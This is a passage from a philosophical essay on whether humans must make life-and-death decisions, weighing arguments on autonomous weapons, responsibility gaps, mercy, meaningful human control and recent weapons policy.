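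Purves and colleagues imagine two soldiers. One is a racist who kills only lawful targets in a just war, but does so out of hatred. The other is a sociopath who joins up because he likes following orders. He takes no pleasure in killing and obeys the rules on sparing civilians and limiting force, but he never sees the harm he causes as a reason to hold back. Purves and colleagues expect us to be uneasy about sending either man to war. Neither has broken a rule of war, so the unease seems to be about why they kill. Anyone who objects to the sociopath should then object to an autonomous weapon, which also kills without moral reasons. Armies let in some sociopaths by accident, but using autonomous weapons would be like recruiting sociopaths as a matter of policy.

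The example of the racist shows at most that bad motives matter, and a machine has no motives. The sociopath is more like a machine, but Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, gives two reasons to distrust our reaction to him. We are supposed to assume that he will always obey the rules, but we know that a real sociopath probably would not, and this affects our reaction. We also think that a human being ought to have a decent inner life, but we don't think this about a weapon.

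Zając then separates the value of an act from the credit its agent deserves and from what it reveals about the agent's character. A sociopath who helps defend his country against an invasion deserves little credit, and his indifference is disturbing, but we would not want him to stop. At most, we could ask him to feel differently while doing the same things, which suggests that our complaint is about him and not about his acts.

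Kant made a similar distinction with a shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep his customers. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but his act has no moral worth. Purves and colleagues say their objection can be put this way: an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, and machines cannot perform acts with moral worth. This seems true of a machine that cannot act for reasons, but it does not show that the machine's acts are wrong. Showing that would require a stronger view, such as Michael Slote's, which implies that an act is right only if it has a virtuous motive. Slote's view has the awkward result that a surgeon who saves a patient purely for fame does not act rightly.

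Killing may be a special case. Some acts, such as giving flowers, get most of their value from the motive, and Purves and colleagues suggest that many acts in war may be like this. Zając replies that defending a country from invasion is more like giving "a lifelong supply of chocolate", which is worth having whatever the giver's motive.

A machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones, such as hatred or revenge. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, concludes that such weapons are morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right reasons but may not. Only ideal troops would be better in this respect, and even then machines might be preferable because of the lives they could save.

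Zając adds that real soldiers join and fight for money, adventure, comradeship or family tradition, so a strict test of motives would disqualify most of them. But this argument overlooks the difference between why people fight and why they shoot at a particular person. Someone who enlisted for the pay can still hold fire because the person in their sights is a child. If soldiers often shoot from habit or fear, however, they compare much less favourably with machines.

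Purves and colleagues treat the lack of right reasons as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that other considerations can outweigh. One of their examples is a "smart" landmine that, unlike an ordinary one, could tell soldiers from civilians. Only the smart mine chooses whom to kill, so their objection applies only to it. They accept this, but say that the smart mine would still be better at sparing civilians. An objection so easily outweighed cannot by itself support the human-decider requirement.

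They also hoped to exempt driverless cars. Dombrovszki argues that they fail, because a car in an unavoidable crash may have to choose which of two people to hit, and it has no moral reasons either. This is a problem for someone who wants to ban only weapons, but a defender of the human-decider requirement can accept that cars are included, since the requirement was never limited to war.

### The martial contract

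Purves and Jenkins later accepted that the argument from right reasons "cuts both ways". With Michael Skerker they tried a different approach, which begins by asking why soldiers may kill one another at all. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, answer with what they call a martial contract:

1. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries. This is why a tourist should obey the local police.
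2. In war, this duty requires soldiers to give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules. Both sides give it up, so each may attack the other. Nobody signs anything, but volunteers take on these terms when they enlist.
3. When soldiers give up this right, the enemy gains a permission, and only a being that can have duties can hold a permission. Such a being recognises moral reasons and can judge when not to use its rights, like a landlord who delays evicting a tenant who has become seriously ill.
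4. A machine cannot have duties, because it does not understand the value of human life. It may follow the laws of war, but it cannot see how they differ in kind from the rules of a game.
5. An officer cannot pass their own permission to something that is unable to hold it. An executive cannot hand over a business negotiation to a seven-year-old daughter.
6. An officer who uses an autonomous weapon therefore breaks the contract and wrongs the soldiers it attacks.

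Skerker and colleagues warn that phrases like "moral gravity" can beg the question, so they try to explain what a machine fails to grasp. On their account, I can appreciate how much someone else's life matters to them only if my own life matters to me. I know that I will die, and I have chosen projects, worked at them and been hurt when they failed. From this I can see that other people's lives matter to them in the same way. Skerker and colleagues do not believe a machine could fear death or enjoy life, so it would lack the experience needed to understand what life means to others. They rank it below a sociopath in this respect, because a sociopath at least values his own life.

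This account handles bad motives better than the earlier one because it requires a capacity to act for moral reasons, which a soldier who kills in anger still has. It also allows a submarine officer to fire a missile at people the officer will never see, because the officer chooses the target and can grapple with what that means. But it does not favour humans just because they are human, as Skerker and colleagues say explicitly. They hold that soldiers give up their right to agents who can reason morally. An army of children or of sadistic killers would break this contract, as would an army of trained dogs.

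To explain what good an unused capacity does for the person who dies, Skerker and colleagues could compare that person to a patient who agrees to an operation by a qualified surgeon. If an unqualified stranger operates instead, the patient has a complaint even if the operation goes perfectly.

The fifth step is harder to defend, and Skerker and colleagues discuss a dilemma raised by a referee. If an autonomous weapon is not an agent, it is a tool, as Sparrow thought, and the officer's own permission covers its use. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their right to it. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons but reply that a sophisticated weapon could be something between a tool and a moral agent. It might follow the rules as well as soldiers do, because it makes fewer mistakes about facts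 and timing, yet lack moral understanding.

That reply accounts for how a machine without moral agency could perform well, but not for why the officer who launches it is no longer the one who attacks. In another of the paper's examples, an accountant who has permission to see a client's finances may not send them to another firm. But the accountant may surely use software to analyse them, and the client cannot complain that the software cannot have duties. The contract forbids autonomous weapons only if such a weapon is more like the other firm than like the software, and it is unclear what could make it so except moral agency.

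Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both the argument from rules and the argument from right reasons. As Skerker and colleagues summarise his view, the weapon makes no decisions of its own but carries out conditional orders from its designers, who are responsible for the deaths. They reply that soldiers' contract is with the people who use weapons; otherwise, a retired engineer might be a lawful target because of an aircraft he helped design 30 years ago. This is a good objection to treating the designer as the one who decides, but it doesn't rule out the commander. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri, who argues that a weapon need not deliberate morally if a conscientious officer uses it only where it can reliably identify permissible targets. The officer's understanding of death would then inform the rule decision, and no human would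 have to make the case decision.

The contract's terms are also open to dispute. Skerker and colleagues say that soldiers can accept the rules of war partly because both sides benefit from them. If autonomous weapons were better at recognising surrender, soldiers on both sides would have a reason to permit enemy officers to use them. The officers would hold that permission, so the weapons would not need it.

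The authors offer the contract partly to explain why people find killing by robots grotesque. They suspect the aversion comes from how people understand soldiering, and they point out that anyone who believes in the moral equality of soldiers may feel it whether or not that belief is true. Revisionist just war theorists reject the belief, and one of the three authors does not feel that death by robot is worse than death by terrorist. Even if this explanation is correct, the weapons could still be permissible. The contract also does not extend naturally to hospitals, because patients do not give up a right not to be attacked.

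### Moral receptiveness

In 2023, Linda Eggert, a philosopher who writes about weapons and driverless cars, described the missing understanding more generally as "moral receptiveness". A receptive agent perceives moral features as moral, for example by seeing that a bystander has a right not to be harmed. The agent can weigh such features against one another, even in situations nothing has prepared it for. It also wants to make the right decision and worries about getting it wrong.

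Eggert illustrates the weighing with the trolley problem. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push someone off a footbridge to stop it, even though both acts kill one person to save five. She doubts that programming or machine learning would let a machine work out the difference. Her doubt looks weaker now that language models can explain the distinction and apply it to new examples.

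Caring about the decision is harder to test. Eggert thinks some choices ought to be difficult. A mother who has to choose which of her two children will live should feel the loss of the other, and if she felt nothing, she would have missed something real. Caring can also improve performance, because a doctor who worries about a mistake checks the scan again, but a machine could match that by checking every scan twice. The objection in principle holds only if caring is valuable in itself, which Eggert suggests but does not try to prove.

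She also raises a problem that she calls agency without duties. We usually say that someone violates a person's right by breaching a duty to that person. An autonomous system can act independently of humans, but it has no duties. Suppose that one kills an innocent pedestrian and that nobody breached a duty in designing or using it. It is then unclear how anyone could have violated the pedestrian's rights. Eggert considers three responses and finds each unsatisfactory:

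- **Bad luck:** we could treat the death like a lightning strike or a shark attack. Eggert objects that people should not lose the protection of their rights because someone has automated the harm.
- **Violation without an agent:** Judith Thomson held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Jeff McMahan replied that moral constraints do not apply to a falling boulder or a charging tiger, so neither can violate a right. Eggert thinks Thomson's view would work here only if we invented a kind of agent that can violate duties but cannot meaningfully fulfil them.
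- **The moral room:** engineers could make the system act as though it had duties. The name comes from John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Eggert replies that fulfilling a duty involves knowing that one has it and deliberately rejecting the alternatives.

McMahan's tiger example suggests a fourth response. A person who releases a tiger in a crowded street can violate people's rights, although the tiger itself cannot. If deploying an autonomous system is sometimes like releasing the tiger, then in those cases the human who deploys it breaches a duty, even though no human chose the victim. Eggert's puzzle remains when everyone took proper care, and the main question in those cases is what we owe the victim afterwards.

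Eggert does not conclude that a human must make every life-and-death decision. She thinks the interest in having a receptive decider might be decisive in criminal sentencing but has no importance in sorting recycling. She leaves most cases in between open, but expects receptiveness to matter most where a decision requires a judgement about justice or sacrifices an innocent person's rights. This sorts decisions by moral difficulty rather than by gravity. Whether an implanted defibrillator should give a shock is a matter of life and death, but it is not a morally difficult decision. Choosing between a long prison sentence and a short one may require far more moral understanding, though nobody will die.

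### Mercy

Someone who understands what a death means may also decide not to cause it. A soldier can spare an enemy they could lawfully kill, as the German pilot did in Heyns's example. Alex Leveringhaus developed this kind of objection in a 2016 book on autonomous weapons. As Zając summarises it, the weapon cannot refrain from attacking once it identifies a lawful target. A human can hold back out of compassion, or refuse an order that is lawful but immoral.

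Zając thinks the appeal to mercy is the only argument from dignity that does not reduce to some other objection, but he doubts that it can justify a ban. We admire merciful soldiers partly because they also tend to treat prisoners and civilians well. A machine could treat prisoners correctly without showing mercy, so this reason for valuing mercy does not apply to machines.

He also thinks that mercy does more harm than we notice. As the Confederate army left Richmond near the end of the American Civil War, the Union general Ulysses Grant saw its soldiers escaping over a bridge. He could not bring himself to fire artillery at them, and he expected to capture them soon. Over the next week they fought his men in some of the most desperate battles of the war, and Grant worried that they would get away and become guerrillas. Grant knew the wider situation and had the authority to put his men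 at risk. A private usually lacks both that knowledge and that authority, so Zając expects the results to be bad on average when privates spare enemies who are still fighting. This assumes that their side is fighting for a good cause. If it isn't, he says, they should not be fighting at all.

But soldiers also fight in unjust wars, where their mercy may save people who should never have been in danger. Zając himself accepts that mercy often made sense in the First World War, when conscripts on both sides spared enemies who posed no immediate threat, which could lead to local truces. An aggressor with autonomous weapons would no longer be restrained by its soldiers' mercy.

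Children are the hardest case for Zając. Paul Scharre has written about serving as a soldier in Afghanistan, where his small unit saw a six-year-old acting as a lookout for the Taliban. The soldiers refused to consider killing the child, although a much larger force might attack them as a result. Zając admits that a machine with ordinary instructions would treat the child like any other combatant. He proposes giving it different instructions in places where children may be fighting. Because no soldier's life is at stake, the machine can take more risks to capture a child alive. This would help where commanders foresee the problem, and they would then be the ones showing mercy, through a rule decision.

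Even if mercy must come from someone who knows the particular case, that doesn't mean a human must make every decision to kill. It is enough that a human can stop the killing and knows when to do so. A governor who can commute a death sentence has this power, whoever imposed the sentence. Medicine often leaves no room for this kind of mercy. When two patients need the last ventilator, a doctor can save one only by letting the other die.

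## Someone must answer for the death, but need not decide each case

Türk's remaining reason for keeping machines away from life-and-death decisions was that nobody can hold an object accountable when something goes wrong. This suggests a different bridging premise, that some human must answer for a death because it is so grave. Answering for a death means having to explain and justify it, and accepting blame and owing amends if the justification fails. A person can do this without having chosen who would die. A hospital committee that wrote the rule for allocating ventilators can answer to the family of a patient who died under that rule, even if a program applied it without consulting the committee.

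On this view, the gravity of life-and-death decisions requires that a human answer for them, but not that a human make each one. Delegating them to machines is acceptable as long as someone is answerable, so a lot depends on whether delegation can leave no one answerable.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. When a machine harms someone, we normally blame its operator or manufacturer, because one of them could have known what it would do and could have controlled it. They have less knowledge and control when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. It then acts on patterns it has picked up from experience, which nobody wrote and which its makers may be unable to predict. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame the operator or manufacturer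 anyway, so society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), nine years before his essay on respect. He had in mind machines that choose their own targets and have something like beliefs and values. His argument runs as follows:

1. An army fights justly only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
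2. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, such as bombing troops who have surrendered.
3. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. The more autonomous it is, the less its choices reflect theirs.
4. The officer who sent it is not responsible either, because the officer's orders did not determine what it chose to attack.
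5. The machine is not responsible, because we cannot punish something that cannot suffer.
6. So nobody is responsible, and an army that uses such a weapon does not fight justly.

Sparrow argued for the first step on the grounds that we owe our enemies at least this much: to value their lives enough that someone accepts responsibility for ending them. An army that kills without anyone being responsible, he thought, treats its enemies like vermin. This resembles the claim that the victim has a right to a human decision, but Sparrow's 2007 argument requires only that someone could fairly take responsibility afterwards.

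### Who answers when the machine makes a mistake?

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman rejects the fourth step. Sparrow relied on the principle that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. Schieman replies that, by this standard, no soldier has ever acted autonomously, because soldiers kill for the ends of a political community and share responsibility with the officers who direct them.

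His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with others, murdered a family of four. Green had told a combat stress team that he wanted to kill Iraqis and had said something similar to his battalion commander, but he remained on duty. Green's guilt does not reduce the guilt of the superiors who let this happen. Similarly, under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's war crime if they had information that should have warned them and failed to take all feasible steps to prevent it. An officer who knows that a weapon sometimes picks the wrong target already has such information.

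Schieman thinks militaries have dealt with such weapons before. In the late 1970s, the US Navy introduced Captor, an undersea mine that launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Every such system has an error rate, so there must have been some risk that Captor would mistake another vessel for a Soviet submarine. The officers who used it were responsible for choosing a time and place that kept this risk low. Schieman's general rule is that the less a weapon can understand morally, the more tightly its commander must restrict where it operates.

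This answers Sparrow when an officer has been careless. It is less convincing when an officer has tested a weapon thoroughly and kept it well away from civilians, and the weapon still kills some. Schieman answers the complaint that blaming this officer would be unfair with "so much the worse for fairness", arguing that command has always been a heavy burden. An army can make officers liable for accidents they could not have prevented, but that does not settle whether anyone deserves the blame, which is what Sparrow asked.

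Miller (2025) argues in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* that if politicians or commanders decide to use a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who have the same information share that responsibility. Miller accepts that there may still be a gap in legal responsibility, but sees none in moral responsibility.

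He thinks responsibility in war is usually shared anyway. If a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, analysts confirm it from drone footage, a commander gives the order and an operator fires, they have killed him together. Adding a machine to this chain does not remove the people from it. But if the commanders were right to risk using an unpredictable weapon, it is unclear what they did wrong when it kills a civilian.

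Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), accept that sometimes no one is to blame for a death. Engineers build to a tolerance, a standard for how reliably something must work. If a bridge meets a reasonable standard and an exceptionally violent storm destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame. We blame the builders if they didn't meet the standard, and whoever set the standard if it was too low. Simpson and Müller think we should treat autonomous weapons the same way. They think it matters most whether using the weapons distributes risk fairly, especially to civilians, and that governments have a duty to regulate the weapons so that it does.

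People who cross a bridge usually benefit from it, but a civilian near an autonomous weapon may get nothing in return for the risk, and the weapon, unlike the bridge, is built to kill. These differences are a reason to demand a much stricter standard for weapons than for bridges, and Simpson and Müller can agree. On their view, someone must still answer for setting the standard, which is a rule decision, even when nobody is to blame for a particular death. The philosopher John Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps.

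If an autonomous weapon attacked only lawful targets and never caused excessive harm to civilians, there would be no responsibility gap, because there would be no wrong for anyone to answer for. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons only because of the gap would have to accept this one, so the objection depends on how well the weapons perform.

Sparrow's first step avoids this result because it covers lawful deaths too. The family of a soldier killed in a lawful attack may still want to know why he had to die. But the government that went to war and the commander who ordered the attack can answer that, whether or not the weapon was autonomous. Susienka would also want someone to have accepted this particular death as their own, but that requires a human to make the decision, not just to answer for it.

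### Fewer deaths or better redress?

Linda Eggert points out that we want different things from responsibility, and that a responsibility gap threatens only some of them. We can punish only a person who is culpable. But people can owe compensation without being to blame, for instance because they caused the harm or benefited from it. Those who use an autonomous system might also agree in advance to pay for any harm it does. The family of a civilian killed by an autonomous weapon could therefore receive compensation even if nobody deserved punishment.

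But Eggert also thinks that putting wrongs right is valuable in itself, and that redress is better when it comes from the person responsible than from someone else who is able to provide it. This can conflict with reducing harm. Suppose human soldiers would wrongly kill 50 civilians in a campaign, and courts could punish those responsible. Autonomous weapons would wrongly kill only ten, but nobody would be culpable for those deaths. Would it be better to use the soldiers?

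Eggert thinks it would seem "fetishistic" to prefer more harm so that we can assign responsibility for it. Redress matters because people's rights matter, and it is better not to violate those rights in the first place. She gives no general rule for weighing redress against preventing violations, and thinks the answer may vary from case to case. If both options caused the same harm, the possibility of redress would be a reason to choose the soldiers.

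The numbers also don't show the change in who dies. Eggert notes that self-driving cars might kill fewer people than human drivers do, but that some of the people they killed would have survived if humans had been driving. Similarly, the ten civilians might include some whom the soldiers would have spared. Their families could accept that the weapons saved lives overall and still think someone owes them an explanation.

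Accountability can also reduce harm. Officers who expect an investigation have a reason to test their weapons, and an investigation may reveal a fault before it causes another death. This strengthens the case for holding a human answerable, but neither this reason nor the value of redress supports a rule as strict as the human-decider requirement.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

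Blaming someone after a death is fair only if that person had some control over it. Diplomats and campaigners had already been calling for "meaningful human control" for several years when Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it in 2018. They adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived two conditions:

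- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If a commander has reason to spare ambulances, for example, the weapon must behave differently when it encounters one.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also appreciate that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

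A human can be in the loop without meeting these conditions. An operator who approves every target a program suggests, without understanding how the program works, does not satisfy the tracing condition and may be there only to take the blame. A machine can also meet both conditions with no one watching it. An implanted defibrillator responds to the relevant fact, a lethal heart rhythm, and the cardiologist who programmed it understands what it will do and can answer for it.

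Meeting both conditions at once may become harder. A weapon that can learn might recognise an ambulance in more situations than one that follows a short list of rules, which would improve tracking. But its officers might understand it less well, which would make tracing harder.

Miller adds that "meaningful" can mean either that people effectively control the weapon or that their control is morally acceptable. He thinks that unpredictability reduces control without necessarily removing it. How much control is enough, in his view, depends on the weapon's power and range, how close civilians are, and what is at stake. A small armed drone over trenches in an area that civilians left long ago might be acceptable, while an autonomous weapon with a nuclear warhead would not be. This is sensible, but if "meaningful" just means "morally acceptable", we cannot explain why a weapon is wrong by saying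 that it lacks meaningful human control, because we would first have to know that it was wrong.

### A ship under attack

Miller describes a warship under attack from a large number of crewed aircraft, with no civilians in the area. The crew cannot aim at so many aircraft by hand, so the commander switches on a system that selects and attacks them automatically. A short delay before each attack gives an operator a chance to stop it. We can divide the decisions as follows:

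| What happens | Who settles it | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| The navy specifies what counts as an attacking aircraft and when a commander may use the system | Naval officers and engineers | Rule decision |
| The commander judges that the area is clear of civilians and switches the system on | The commander | Rule decision |
| The system selects one aircraft and fires at it | The machine | Case decision |
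| The operator notices that an aircraft belongs to an ally and stops the attack | The operator | Case decision |

The second row is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. If the commander sees eight aircraft on the radar and means to destroy all eight, switching on the system is close to making eight case decisions at once. If the commander leaves the system on all night in case something approaches, the commander has only made a rule.

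Miller distinguishes between selecting a target before a mission and selecting one during it, which is different from the distinction between case decisions and rule decisions. The US government chose Osama bin Laden as a target before the raid that killed him, but this was still a case decision because it concerned one particular person. A human can therefore make a case decision well in advance, and the soldiers or machine at the scene then only have to identify the right person. The commander's decision is a rule decision because it covers any aircraft that fits a description, whenever it is made.

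Miller does not think anyone has to make a separate moral judgement about each aircraft. The commanders answer for the decision to use the system, and the operator answers for failing to stop it when necessary. However, he insists that the operator be able to override the system, and assumes that lethal weapons without an override are unacceptable. If what matters is having someone to answer for the deaths, it is hard to see why an override should always be required. In a mass attack, the operator may have a second or two to consider each aircraft. Most of the control comes from the commander, who must know how often the system mistakes friends for enemies and whether it stops firing at an aircraft that turns away.

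Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that the greatest challenge is speed rather than autonomy as such. When weapons communicate and attack within microseconds, people have no time to think. For Saxon, the essential question is which responsibilities of human reasoning we should never delegate, rather than whether a human or a machine should decide to use lethal force. These responsibilities include complex judgements about values, such as how much harm to civilians an attack can justify. He wants engineers to build weapons that depend on cooperation with people and operate slowly enough for those people to apply the law.

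Slowing the ship's defences could get its crew killed, and with no civilians nearby, there is less need for the kind of judgement Saxon wants to protect. His proposal makes more sense for an attack on a city, but an army that slows its weapons may lose to one that does not. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised US targeting guidance from April 2026 warns that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the guidance concerns the future, but they show how military pressure might lead an army to abandon a promise to keep a human in the loop.

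Susienka noted that courts are rarely short of time. Anyone who objects to a program passing sentence must therefore object to the delegation itself, as Saxon does when a decision requires complex judgements about values.

### What governments have agreed to

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that anyone who commands or operates a weapon it covers be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The latest public version appears to be the one that The Cove dates to 25 January 2023. The directive does not apply to mines, even though a mine goes off without anyone making a judgement about the person who steps on it.

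The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says that no fixed level of judgement suits every situation. War on the Rocks notes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and places the human judgement in the decision to authorise force before anyone deploys the weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes a stricter practice, in which commanders and operators must remain able to understand, intervene in and override the system. Neither of these two standards requires a human to decide each case, but a weapon that loses contact with its operators after launch could satisfy only the one War on the Rocks describes.

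The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due in early September, but no new version seems to be public. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a law that would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This comes very close to requiring only that a human be answerable.

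The group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised them for delegates the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The elements require control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. People must also be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, which resembles the tracing condition. The elements also include measures on responsibility and accountability.

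The wording lets states disagree about what they have accepted. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey declared that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, including deleting important paragraphs. At an earlier session in March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had welcomed a draft that ruled out transferring responsibility to machines, but argued that people can meaningfully take responsibility only if they have meaningful control.

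The US directive and the experts' elements both call for human judgement at some point in the use of a weapon, but allow a machine to decide individual cases. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target humans directly goes further, because it would reserve any decision to aim at a person for humans.

### Does anyone decide that this person dies?

A defender of the human-decider requirement can object that this argument addresses a different question. On the warship, the commander decides that the system will attack any aircraft of a certain kind, but nobody decides that any particular pilot will die. If that is acceptable, moral gravity does not require a human decider.

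The objection is correct, though supporters of answerability could reply that soldiers have always killed people they did not individually choose. Soldiers who lay an ambush decide to kill whichever enemies come down the road, and nobody doubts that they are responsible for the deaths. But they also see who comes, and can hold their fire if it is a school bus. Delegation removes this last check, so it needs a justification that the ambush does not. There may be one, but it cannot be that a human decided each case.

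Answerability requires less than a human decision in each case in one respect, but it can require more in another. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) proposes that, at a minimum, human judgement must be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome. She applies this test to AI agents that use language models to combine battlefield information. Suppose a commander tells such an agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent decides which cameras to trust, what to look at next, how much evidence is enough and when to consult a human.

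An officer might then approve an attack on one of the other trucks. A human has made the case decision, but the officer believed the hostage was not in that truck largely because of the agent's choices. If the agent was wrong and nobody can reconstruct how it reached its conclusion, the officer can say little more than that the system seemed reliable. The warship's commander never chose an individual target but could explain the deaths there much better. Davidovic concludes that, for the foreseeable future, militaries cannot justifiably use such agents to combine data or manage battles in lethal operations.

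She may underestimate how much the humans' intentions still explain. The commander's orders explain why anyone was attacking trucks, and a general who chose to rely on the agent can explain that choice. But these explanations would be the same whichever truck the officer had attacked, and the family of someone killed in a truck will want to know why the officer attacked that one.

The gravity of a decision affects how good an explanation we can demand. We also expect someone to answer for a faulty toaster, so the need for an answerable human is not unique to life-and-death decisions. But a customer may have to accept that one toaster in a million will fail for reasons nobody can discover, while a family can reasonably expect a much better explanation from a hospital that let their father die. If the hospital's rule gave the last ventilator to the patient most likely to survive, the hospital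 can show the family the rule and the test results that counted against him. If a program gave him a low score for reasons nobody at the hospital understands, the family will not get a real explanation, even if a doctor approved the decision.

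## The case that no human decider is required

Opponents of the human-decider requirement can accept everything its defenders say about the gravity of killing. Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, told Fox News in December 2025 that life-and-death decisions are "too morally fraught an area" for an army to turn down the best technology available (Thubron, 2025, *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*). Luckey sells such weapons, so his opinion is poor evidence that they work, but his reasoning still deserves an answer.

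The case relies on the premise that the graver a decision is, the stronger the reason to give it to whoever, or whatever, makes the fewest mistakes. This is the same bridging premise that fitted Mary Wareham's remark about errors in battle. People already think this way about one another. Many patients would let a trainee take their blood but would want an experienced surgeon for a heart operation.

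In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor argued that the answer should depend in good part on evidence about what computers do and what effects they have. Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985* (2020) quotes two questions that Moor wanted people to ask. The first is how competent the computer is and how it has shown this. The second is why, given our basic goals and values, it is better than a human in this situation. Someone who values a human decision for its own sake can raise that under the second question. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, by contrast, held that computers are alien to human life and so should not make decisions about it, however competent they are.

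Sometimes the alternative to a sophisticated machine is a cruder one. Purves and colleagues compared a smart landmine with an ordinary one. Luckey drew the same comparison in a TED talk quoted in Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*, using the example of a mine that cannot distinguish a school bus from Russian armour. The human-decider requirement rules out both kinds of mine, so it gives an army that will lay mines anyway no reason to choose the kind that can make that distinction.

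### Fear, anger and self-preservation

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known argument that machines could make fewer mistakes. A soldier who cannot tell whether the man in a doorway has a gun may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. A robot does not need to protect itself, so its commander can order it to wait, at the risk of losing it if the man is armed. A robot can also be built without emotions such as fear and anger, which push soldiers towards crimes.

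Arkin also hoped that robots would avoid the human tendency, under stress, to fit new information to existing beliefs. He says this probably played a part when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expected robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information faster. Robots working beside soldiers could also report crimes they observed, which might deter some crimes.

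Arkin's evidence about humans includes a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. This finding supports Arkin's case most, because it connects misconduct to anger, which a machine lacks.

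But the survey covers only humans. Their bad behaviour leaves open whether robots would behave better, and robots may fail in ways that humans don't. Sparrow points out that in some countries men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and that an unconscious soldier can look just like one lying in ambush. Machine vision has improved greatly since Sparrow wrote this in 2016, but recognising that a weapon is carried for honour also requires knowledge of local customs.

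Another figure Arkin cites could weaken his case. In US Army interviews from the Second World War, only 15 per cent of the men had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had the chance. Arkin uses these numbers, which historians have since disputed, to show how hard it is to turn people into effective soldiers. But if they are even roughly right, human reluctance to shoot has spared many lives. Robots would not hold their fire against a lawful target, so an army of them might kill fewer civilians by mistake and still kill more people overall.

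A few years later, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin wrote that if robots came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, there might be a "moral imperative" to use them. He still supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, and he wanted robots to assist soldiers in narrowly defined situations. He insisted that a human must always be responsible for their use, but he did not require a human to make each decision. Luckey has sounded stricter at times. According to UTS's *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and the future of war*, he told an audience that Anduril's software makes no life-or-death decisions without a person who is directly responsible.

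### What a human decision could cost

An invented example shows what is at stake if a machine is more accurate. Suppose a health service makes 10,000 decisions about which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed, and each wrong choice results in one death that the right choice would have prevented. Doctors choose wrongly in 2 per cent of cases and a program in 1 per cent. The service could have a doctor review the program's choices. The doctor catches 30 of the program's 100 errors, but wrongly reverses 0.5 per cent of its 9,900 correct decisions.

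| Who decides (invented figures) | Wrongful deaths | How the number arises |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 200 | 2 per cent of 10,000 |
| The program alone | 100 | 1 per cent of 10,000 |
| The program, with a doctor reviewing each case | About 120 | 70 errors the doctor misses, plus about 50 correct decisions the doctor reverses |

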